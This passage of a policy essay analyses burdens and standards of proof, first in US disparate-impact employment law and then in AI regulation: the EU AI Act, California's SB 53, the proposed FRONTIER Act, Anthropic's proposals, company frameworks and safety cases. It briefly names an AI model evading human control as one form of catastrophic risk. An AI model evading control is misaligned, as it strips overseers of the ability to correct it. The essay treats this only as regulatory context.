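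The four-fifths rule therefore favours the worker when there are few applicants and the employer when there are many, while the significance test does the opposite. The next table gives approximate error rates for both tests, assuming that a neutral practice selects 40 percent of both men and women and a harmful one selects 40 percent of men and 28 percent of women, a true ratio of 0.70. False findings include only findings of a disparity against women.

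| Applicants in each group | Four-fifths rule: false finding | Four-fifths rule: missed disparity | Significance test: false finding | Significance test: missed disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% | 39% | 2.5% | 87% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% | 2.5% | 57% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 7% | 2.5% | 2% |

An employer with 20 applicants in each group and a perfectly fair hiring test would fail the four-fifths rule more than a quarter of the time. The significance test protects that employer, but under it workers there would hardly ever prove a real disparity. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the harmful practice, they would need about 245 applicants in each group.

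A legislature that requires both tests gives every employer the benefit of whichever test is more favorable to it, and one that accepts either test gives every worker the same advantage. If the employer selects 40 percent of men, the two cut-offs coincide at about 280 applicants in each group. Below that number, any gap large enough to be significant also fails the four-fifths rule, so the significance test favors the employer. Above it, any gap that fails the four-fifths rule is also significant, so the four-fifths rule favors the employer.

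### Passing rates or failure rates

*Jones* shows how much a threshold's wording can matter. From 1999 the Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year. Over eight years, about 1.3 percent of tests on black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3 percent of tests on white officers and cadets. Ten black plaintiffs, most of them dismissed officers, denied using cocaine and argued that the test produced false positives in hair types common among black people.

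The trial judge ruled for the department. Califano and Kappelman (2012) report that the black pass rate was at least 97 percent of the white rate, well above four-fifths, and that the judge refused to compare failure rates because the guidelines refer to "selection" rates. Black officers failed more than four times as often as white officers, so comparing failure rates would have given the opposite answer.

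The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the ruling. Taken together, the results differed by more than seven standard deviations from what chance would predict, and the court held that workers need not also prove that a disparity is large. To show what the four-fifths rule can miss, Kayatta gave the example of a police force that dismissed 90 of its 500 black officers and none of its 1,200 white officers. The force would pass because 82 percent of the black officers would keep their jobs. But if it gave a pay rise to 12 white officers and 3 black officers, it would fail, because 0.6 percent is less than four-fifths of 1 percent. Applying the rule to dismissals instead would be no better, since dismissing one black officer and no white officers would then count as a disparity.

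### How courts have split

Most federal appeals courts accept a threshold of about two standard deviations, but they disagree about whether the gap must also be large enough to matter. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit found no disparate impact because the difference, though statistically significant, was "of limited magnitude". The First Circuit held in *Jones* that the gap need not be large, and DCI Consulting's *Jones et. al. v. Boston Police Department* cites a similar Seventh Circuit ruling from 2001. The Second Circuit's approach protects large employers from suits over small gaps. Under *Jones*, the large employer in the example would have to justify its test.

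The First Circuit had also refused to let a worker rely on the four-fifths rule when the sample was small. It has therefore consistently preferred the significance test, whichever side that helps.

Kayatta acknowledged good arguments for considering the size of a disparity. The EEOC's guidelines seem to require it, and a tiny disparity is unlikely to conceal deliberate discrimination. But statisticians have no accepted measure of practical importance, which depends on what happens to the people affected. A gap of one percentage point matters more if it ends careers than if it affects one part of a promotion exam. Kayatta also expected the later stages of a case to deal with small disparities. If a practice serves no business need, an employer has little reason to keep it, however few people it harms. If it does, the worker must show "with equal confidence" that an alternative would have less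 impact.

That last requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose the large employer justifies its test, and the women propose one that would halve the gap from 3 points to 1.5. Even if the employer tried the new test on another 10,000 applicants and saw exactly that improvement, the difference between the two gaps would be only about 1.1 standard deviations, so the women could not prove that their alternative reduced the disparity they had proved. Kayatta's solution is a persuasive way to filter out small disparities, but the employer still has to pay for a defence at the second stage.

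The Boston case followed this course. In a second appeal, decided in December 2016, the First Circuit considered the remaining two stages. It found the department had justified the hair test, but that a reasonable factfinder could decide that another method would have met the department's needs with less effect on black officers (Mealey's, 2017).

### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules and to review pending cases that relied on them. The order also told the attorney general to repeal or amend similar rules for organisations that receive federal money, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The Justice Department rescinded its own rules of this kind in December.

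The next major step was the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions by race. An employer that fears liability for unequal results, the opinion argues, will be tempted to hire by quota. To avoid this, the office would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would change each stage of the case:

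| Stage | Title VII since 1991 | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The worker proves that a particular practice caused it | The same, but with a "robust" causation requirement from the first filing |
| Justification | The employer proves job-relatedness and business necessity | Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed job related, and only irrational or arbitrary practices fail |
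| Alternative | The worker proves that one exists and the employer refuses it | The alternative must be equally effective, and the worker loses if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable |

The change at the second stage matters most. An employer would still have to give a reason for its test, but almost any plausible reason would be enough. In practice, this would put workers roughly back where they were under *Wards Cove*, which Congress rejected in 1991. The standard at the third stage would also become stricter than a preponderance, because a worker would lose if the proposed alternative was probably as good but the point was debatable. The office acknowledges that stricter readings of the statute are possible, but argues that they would conflict with the Constitution. It relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a provision of the Voting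 Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

*The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, stresses that the opinion binds the EEOC but is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. The EEOC's chair welcomed the opinion. In July the commission's published plans included rescinding the Uniform Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes this as a statement of intent that did not change the law. The proposal later went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In October the EEOC withdrew its guidance on criminal background checks, as SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports. Another agency, the OPM, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring.

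Despite the June opinion, Title VII still contains the three stages, and workers can still sue private employers under it, as Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court (*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). If judges accept them, the law will change for private suits too. Until then, an employer faces much less risk from the federal government, but an employee with a good case can still rely on the 1991 act.

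Federal policy may still make private suits harder by reducing the evidence available. The EEOC has voted to propose ending the reports in which employers disclose their workforce demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Repealing the four-fifths rule would matter less in court, since many judges already give it little weight. Employers would lose a simple official test for checking their own hiring, though they could still do the calculation.

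### Using a bright line as a screen

The four-fifths rule works best as a screen. An employer can apply it without a statistician, and an agency can use it to decide whom to investigate. It causes trouble when people treat the result as a finding of liability. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), 64 percent of white candidates passed a New Haven firefighters' promotion exam, compared with 37.5 percent of black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city discarded the results for fear of a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that doing so was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The ratio established only the first stage of a disparate impact case, and the city had not shown that the exam was unjustified or that a better alternative existed.

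A bright line also gives employers a number to aim at. The small employer in the example could reach a ratio of 0.80 by selecting four more women, without making its test any better at finding good workers. The Office of Legal Counsel is right to worry about this incentive, but its remedy goes further than the problem requires. Employers have less reason to hire to meet a number if they know that a sound justification will protect them, and the 1991 act already provides that defence. A drafter can strengthen it by stating what evidence would be enough, as long as meeting that standard is easier than manipulating the result.

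The same trade-offs apply to a screen for AI models. Suppose a regulator investigates every model that scores above 50 percent on a set of dangerous tasks, however many tasks the tester runs. The regulator would investigate a harmless model with a true success rate of 45 percent about 25 percent of the time if the tester ran 20 tasks, but only 0.2 percent of the time if the tester ran 800. Suppose instead that the regulator investigates any model whose score is higher than its predecessor's by a statistically significant margin. If the tester ran 5,000 tasks on each model, an increase from 47 to 50 percent would be enough to trigger an investigation.

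A drafter can avoid both problems by stating separately how large a difference matters and how sure the tester must be that the difference is at least that large, much as an equivalence test does with its margin. The rule should also set a minimum sample and define the rate, since the result in *Jones* depended on whether to count passes or failures. Results like the small employer's, which are compatible with both a serious problem and none, should lead to more testing where that is possible. An employer cannot easily find hundreds of extra applicants, but an AI tester can usually run more tasks.

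## Finding who bears the burden in current AI rules

The laws on advanced AI now in force in the European Union and the US states mostly require developers to test models, publish documents and report accidents. None of them makes a developer prove that a general-purpose model is safe before releasing it. Several proposals in the US Congress would let the government stop a release, and they differ mainly in who must convince whom once someone suspects a model is dangerous. The same questions apply to every law and proposal: what it restricts by default, who must prove what, to what standard, by whose method, and what happens while doubt remains.

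### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will.

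Article 52 lets the provider rebut the presumption by submitting, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments inadequate, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. The presumption therefore shifts the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production, as Edmund Morgan thought presumptions should. The Act doesn't state how sure the Commission must be, but "exceptionally" suggests that few providers will succeed.

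Below 10²⁵ operations, the Commission bears the burden instead. It can still place a smaller model in the class, but it must first find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. If a model's abilities are unclear, the Commission wins when training took slightly more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider wins when it took slightly less. Computing power only indicates what similar models can do, but the provider can respond with evidence about the model itself.

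A provider that fails to rebut the presumption may still sell its model, but it must run its own evaluations using state-of-the-art methods, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If it follows an approved code of practice, it can rely on the code to show compliance. Otherwise, it must show that its own measures are adequate, which is a second burden.

The Commission must establish more before it takes stronger measures. It can test a model itself or appoint experts to test it, and it can demand safeguards if the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began to apply in August 2025,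 and under the Act's timetable the Commission could fine these providers from a year later.

### Disclosure laws in the states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

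Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, of at most $1 million per violation. The statute sets no standard of proof for these suits, so the state's default applies and the attorney general must prove the violation by a preponderance of the evidence. The violation is a missing report, a false statement or a broken promise, so the attorney general doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous, and proving that alone would not establish a violation.

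California makes the promises in a developer's framework enforceable, but it lets the developer write the framework and choose its limits and test methods. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 50 percent of a set of dangerous tasks. If a model scores 60 percent and the developer adds no safeguards, the attorney general has a simple case. If the framework instead sets the limit at 90 percent, or tests the model without tools, the same release may be legal.

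SB 53 shifts the burden of proof in one kind of dispute, over retaliation against whistleblowers. An employee who reports a danger and then loses their job must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The legislature evidently thought that wrongly leaving a whistleblower unprotected was worse than wrongly penalising an employer, but it made no similar judgement about dangerous models.

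New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

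A June 2026 federal executive order created voluntary reviews of advanced models (Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026)). A developer that declines a review has no burden of proof to meet.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which has not become law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a September committee vote and for new language on keeping models contained, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

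The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the bill until Congress amended it.

Developers could release models without permission, but all of them would have to publish a report on each new model. Larger developers would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent evaluator to judge whether its precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

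Under the bill, the evaluator would need a licence. To get one, it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and convince the Under Secretary that every part of its testing plan is adequate. If a model it had verified later turned out to be inadequately protected, the evaluator would lose its licence unless it could show that it had found the problem and that the developer had ignored its advice. The bill therefore applies a permission rule to evaluators and a prohibition rule to models.

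Under the bill, an injured person would find it hard to sue a careless evaluator. Licensed evaluators would be immune except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and the plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Losing the licence would therefore be the main penalty for poor work.

### What an emergency order requires

Section 8 would allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an evaluator that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on this ground.

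The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. As in the Benzene case, the government would have to prove that a risk exists, but not that the harm will probably happen. The bill sets no numerical threshold for "material", so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster might or might not qualify.

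The word "imminent" may add little, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Under a literal reading, a model that creates a material risk today would qualify even if the disaster were probably years away. A court might well read the phrase more narrowly, because otherwise the emergency power would cover almost every model that poses a catastrophic risk. The definition also omits the model's benefits, so a model could satisfy its evaluator, who weighs benefits against risks, and still be subject to an emergency order.

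The Secretary could act in two steps, starting with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the risk is too immediate. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days.

The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary, who issued the order, may also choose the hearing officer. If the developer requests a hearing on the first day, it gets a decision by about day 30, and the provisional order lapses a week later. If it waits until the tenth day, the order may last until the 45-day limit.

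To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order, with a written finding that sets out the facts and main reasons, before the provisional order lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on the facts at that date. If the Secretary misses a deadline, the restriction ends, and a second provisional order requires materially different facts. Delay therefore favours the developer, as it did Bayer in the Baytril case, where the drug stayed on the market during nearly five years of proceedings.

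### The meaning of "adequate evidence"

The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", but the phrase already has a meaning in US procurement law. An agency can suspend a contractor from new government work on adequate evidence of wrongdoing, which the regulations define as enough information to support a reasonable belief that it happened. A federal appeals court has compared this with the probable cause that police need for an arrest. To bar the contractor for a longer fixed period, the agency needs a preponderance of the evidence.

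If courts read the FRONTIER Act in the same way, the Secretary could win at the hearing even if the model was probably not dangerous. If "adequate" meant a probability of 25 percent, and the dispute concerned the 200-task test with its limit of 50 percent, the Secretary could restrict any model that scored above about 47.6 percent. A dangerous model with a true rate of 55 percent would escape restriction only about 2 percent of the time, but a harmless one with a true rate of 45 percent would be restricted about 23 percent of the time. Under the 75 percent standard, these two error rates are swapped.

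That may be a reasonable trade for an order that lasts 45 days. It is harder to defend for one that the Secretary can renew indefinitely, and the bill does not state what standard of proof a final order requires. The APA's preponderance rule probably would not supply one, because it applies to formal hearings, which the bill does not clearly require. A drafter could follow procurement law by keeping "adequate evidence" for provisional orders and requiring a preponderance for final ones.

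The rules on method leave a similar gap. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on a finding, the Secretary must apply them and attach the results before making the finding. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a provisional order can come before the assessment. A Secretary who did not want to be bound by a method could therefore publish none. Developers would then have no notice of the test, much as Chrysler did not know where to place the block in the seat belt test.

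Courts would offer the developer limited help. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If a provisional order lapsed after 45 days, the developer might never be able to challenge the evidence for it. A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or unlawful, a standard that defers to the Secretary. The order would normally stay in force during the case.

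A developer that disobeyed would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison. The government would have to sue for the civil penalty and prove that the developer disobeyed. But the developer could not argue in its defense that a final order was mistaken.

The Secretary must cancel an order if its stated conditions for cancellation are met, or if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can apply for cancellation and must get an answer within 14 days, but the bill does not specify who bears the burden of persuasion. If the developer does, an order issued on some evidence of danger could stay in force because the developer has too little evidence of safety, even if the government could not prove that the model is dangerous.

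### Anthropic's framework and its leaked draft

The AI developer Anthropic (2026) published its own proposals in June, in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It suggests that governments should eventually have a way to block or deter the release of very dangerous models, and it offers several designs. In one, an agency could act when it identified any of four violations:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations
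- the independent evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards

The first three violations concern missing or unreliable evidence. An agency could fine a developer for them, or stop it from releasing more models until it corrected the violations, without proving that any model is dangerous. This resembles a burden of production on the developer, which would have to supply a credible evaluation but would not have to persuade the government that the evaluation proves safety.

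For the fourth violation, the framework suggests limiting the agency's discretion. The agency could rely on what the developer or the evaluator found, but could not act on its own assessment of the risk. If government scientists found a danger the evaluator had missed, the agency might have no grounds to act unless it could fault the evaluator's qualifications, independence or access. The framework also suggests that the agency might have to sue for any remedy. In urgent cases, it could impose a temporary restriction, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

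In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, as described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court and showing that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm threshold is close to the FRONTIER Act's, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

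Both proposals put the burden on the government, but they would treat a doubtful case very differently. Suppose experts are evenly divided over whether a new model could guide a novice through making a weapon. Under the FRONTIER Act, that split would probably count as adequate evidence, so the Secretary could block the model first and defend the order later before a deferential court. Under the October draft, a judge would decide the facts, and the government would lose on evenly balanced evidence if the ordinary civil standard applied. People could use the model until the judge ruled, unless the court granted temporary relief.

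Safety advocates objected strongly to the draft. Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer argued that it would make dangerous models much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would. He also argued that it sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". According to Stanciuc, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, calling its wording "not precise enough".

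The two main objections are connected. A government that must prove its case in court needs good evidence, and under the draft much of it would come from evaluators whom developers choose and pay. If those evaluators do not look hard for dangerous abilities, Commerce will have little to show a judge. The draft requires them to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but this only helps if they find one. Requiring a court's approval is easier to defend when the evaluators are licensed, or when the government can test models itself.

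### Other proposals in Congress

Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of the terms under discussion in September. Developers of the most capable models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Negotiators disagreed about who should test the models and had not published the bill's text.

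US senators were also considering whether to let the Commerce Secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A power to request proof gives the developer a burden of production, but it does not settle who wins if the proof is unconvincing. If the developer must satisfy the Secretary, the duty of care could work much like a permission rule for models that the Secretary asks about. If the Secretary must show that the precautions are unreasonable, the duty remains a prohibition rule.

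Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal take another approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. The bill would create a federal testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part and supplied the required information. A developer that released one anyway would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But a developer that complied could still release a model that did badly on the tests, so the bill requires developers to produce evidence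 without requiring them to persuade anyone. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit AI far beyond human ability. Reason reported in November 2026 that it would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits and pause advanced development. In an ordinary enforcement case, the government would have to prove that a particular system falls within the ban, and in a criminal trial it would have to do so beyond a reasonable doubt. The government would carry this burden even though a ban, which lets no applicant earn an exemption by proving that a system is safe, sounds stricter than a licence. A list of precursor traits makes the government's case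 easier to prove if each trait is simple to measure, but it also catches more systems that would never have become superintelligent.

None of these bills seems close to passing. There are dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In September, members of both parties told the Associated Press that they expected little movement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

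### Company frameworks

Until Congress acts, US developers' own rules most directly determine how they treat a doubtful test result. California's law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the default a company chooses can become a legal duty.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, reversed the usual null hypothesis by requiring staff to show that a new model was far enough below a dangerous-capability threshold. If they could not, the company would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

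The company applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one trial, people drafting plans for acquiring biological weapons scored 25 percent on average with only the internet and 63 percent when they also had Opus 4. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make such weapons, but it could no longer do so for Opus 4. Although it had not concluded that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, it released the model with stronger security and with filters for requests about these weapons.

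If the model was below the threshold, the precaution wasted some of Anthropic's computing power and needlessly blocked some legitimate questions from scientists. Not releasing the model would have been a much greater loss. A company can much more easily place the burden of proof on itself when failing to meet it means adding safeguards than when it means abandoning a product. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now relies more on regular risk reports, so the Opus 4 decision shows how the earlier rule worked but doesn't guarantee the company will decide the same way again.

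OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards when a model reaches a "High" level of capability, which could mean waiting for proof that it has. But OpenAI has sometimes acted earlier. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework uses "early warning" tests with alert levels set below the capability that matters, so the company starts to respond before a model reaches it, as with a guard band.

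The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework comes closer to waiting until danger is shown. It places a model in the most serious category if the model would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic outcomes, and in the next category if the model gives significant help towards one. Both categories require a positive finding, so if Meta's tests were inconclusive, the framework would not by itself require the company to hold the model back.

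Under all these frameworks, whatever their wording, the company chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides whether they are convincing. The burden of persuasion therefore protects the public less, because the company only has to persuade its own executives.

The table compares the main rules and proposals. "Default" marks a standard that would probably apply because the text does not set one.

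| Rule | Restricted from the start | Who must prove what | Standard | Whose method | While doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, above 10²⁵ operations (in force) | Nothing, but extra safety duties apply | The provider: the model poses no systemic risk | "Sufficiently substantiated" arguments | The provider's, though the Commission can run its own tests | The extra duties apply and the model stays on sale |
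| California's SB 53 (in force) | Release without the required report | The state: the developer broke a disclosure rule or its own framework | Preponderance (default) | The developer's | The model stays available |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order (proposed) | Nothing | The Commerce Secretary: there is an imminent catastrophic risk | "Adequate evidence" at the hearing | The Secretary's | The Secretary can block the model for up to 45 days |
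| FRONTIER Act, final order (proposed) | Nothing | The Commerce Secretary: the same risk, in a written finding | Not stated | The Secretary's published methods, if any | The Secretary can block the model for 90 days at a time |
| Anthropic's October draft (unofficial) | Nothing | The Commerce Department: the risk is foreseeable and imminent | Preponderance (default) | The court weighs each side's evidence | The model stays available unless a court intervenes |
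| Senate talks (no published text) | Undecided | The developer may have to show reasonable precautions on request | Undecided | Disputed | Undecided |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (proposed) | Release without joining federal testing | The government: the developer did not take part | Preponderance (default) | The federal programme's | The developer can release the model once it takes part |
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 version | Release without stronger safeguards | The company's staff: the model is below the threshold | The company's judgement | The company's | The company adds safeguards |
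| Meta's framework, 2025 version | Nothing | The company's staff: the model has reached a risk level | The company's judgement | The company's | The company can release the model |

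## Choosing between a prohibition and a permission for dangerous AI capabilities

A permission rule would keep a model off the market while it is unclear whether the model is dangerous, which would reverse the default in almost every AI rule now in force.

With a low enough standard of proof, a prohibition can stop as many tested models as a permission rule. On the 200-task test, a developer that must prove safety with 95 percent confidence fails if the model scores above 44.2 percent. A government that must prove only a 5 percent chance of danger could block the model at the same scores. A legislature that fears a catastrophe could therefore leave the burden on the government and lower the standard, but this would not stop an untested model.

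### The case for permission

In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for throat infections. The company had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, recounts how the disaster led Congress to require evidence of safety before a new drug goes on sale.

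FDA inspectors could at least collect the 234 gallons that remained. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall them, because anyone may have copied them. A developer that keeps the weights private can switch the model off, but it cannot take back weapon instructions that a user has already saved. Navaie argues that a safety claim should require stronger evidence as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

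US nuclear regulators already expect a reactor's designers to show that core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years. *Affirmative safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, would similarly have AI regulators set a limit for each type of risk and require developers to show that they stay below it. Its illustrative limit for biological weapons is 1 in 100,000, but it does not specify whether this is per year, per model or per company. If the limit applied to each model each year, 100 models could together create a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year.

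Aviation is the most popular precedent for a permission rule. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a similar system for AI, in which the government could block or reverse a release (Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). *Certified Safe* counts only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count predates the collision over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. It also leaves out two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346. The US aviation regulator had certified that aircraft after leaving much of the work to Boeing's staff, so a permission rule protects the public only if someone independent checks the applicant's evidence.

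### Safety cases

Under a permission rule, developers need a way to prove that a model is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them. In the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, some regulators must approve a safety case before they license a facility.

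Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million a year. The developer argues that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because its abilities fall short of several limits, and supports each claim with test results. The case also allows for a year of expected improvements in prompts and scaffolds. If the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new case.

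A score below 50 percent on the 200-task test would be one piece of evidence in such a case. The developer would also have to explain why a model with that score is very unlikely to kill 1,000 people. Nobody could confirm this by observation, since that would take about 30 million years of use without such a disaster. The case therefore depends on a chain of reasoning, and each uncertain step makes the conclusion less probable, as in the conjunction paradox.

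*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using limits on risk mainly to help set limits on capabilities, which testers can measure more reliably than risk. It also warns that a company that must stay below a risk limit has a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

Specialists in older industries doubt that AI developers are using safety cases properly. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most AI proposals treat a model as safe to release because its developer has looked for problems and found none. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but their main argument is that they reduced the risks at each stage of design. A document written at the end to justify a release can become what critics call "paper safety". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component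 of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers work in a hurry and increasingly use AI to write such documents, so a coherent safety case no longer shows that anyone understands the system. They would require decision-makers to show that they can explain the case, challenge it and use it to make predictions.

These criticisms are serious but do not refute the argument for permission. A regulator could ask for evidence from all of a model's development and question the people who signed the document. However, Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although most practitioners believe they do.

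### The case for prohibition

Opponents of a permission rule object that nobody can yet prove an advanced model safe, so requiring proof would amount to a ban. A developer can argue that a weak model lacks dangerous abilities, but Buhl and colleagues concede that no one yet knows how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous abilities.

The rule can become a ban, depending on the model and on what the developer has to prove. A model with a true success rate of 40 percent would usually pass the 200-task test at 95 percent confidence. A model well above the limit would almost never pass, so its developer would have to prove that its safeguards work. If no method could prove that to the required standard, the rule would ban the model until someone found one. Some supporters of a permission rule would welcome this result, but a legislature that wants it should debate it openly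 as a ban.

Delay does harm even when the agency eventually approves the model. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that developers must recover their costs in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of waiting hurts them. This argument is most convincing when some competitors face no review. If every model waited equally long, each would stay ahead of its competitors for as long as before, and the delay would mainly hurt users, who would get every improvement later. Amodei notes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory process. If an AI review took even one year, newer models would often have overtaken a model by the time it was approved.

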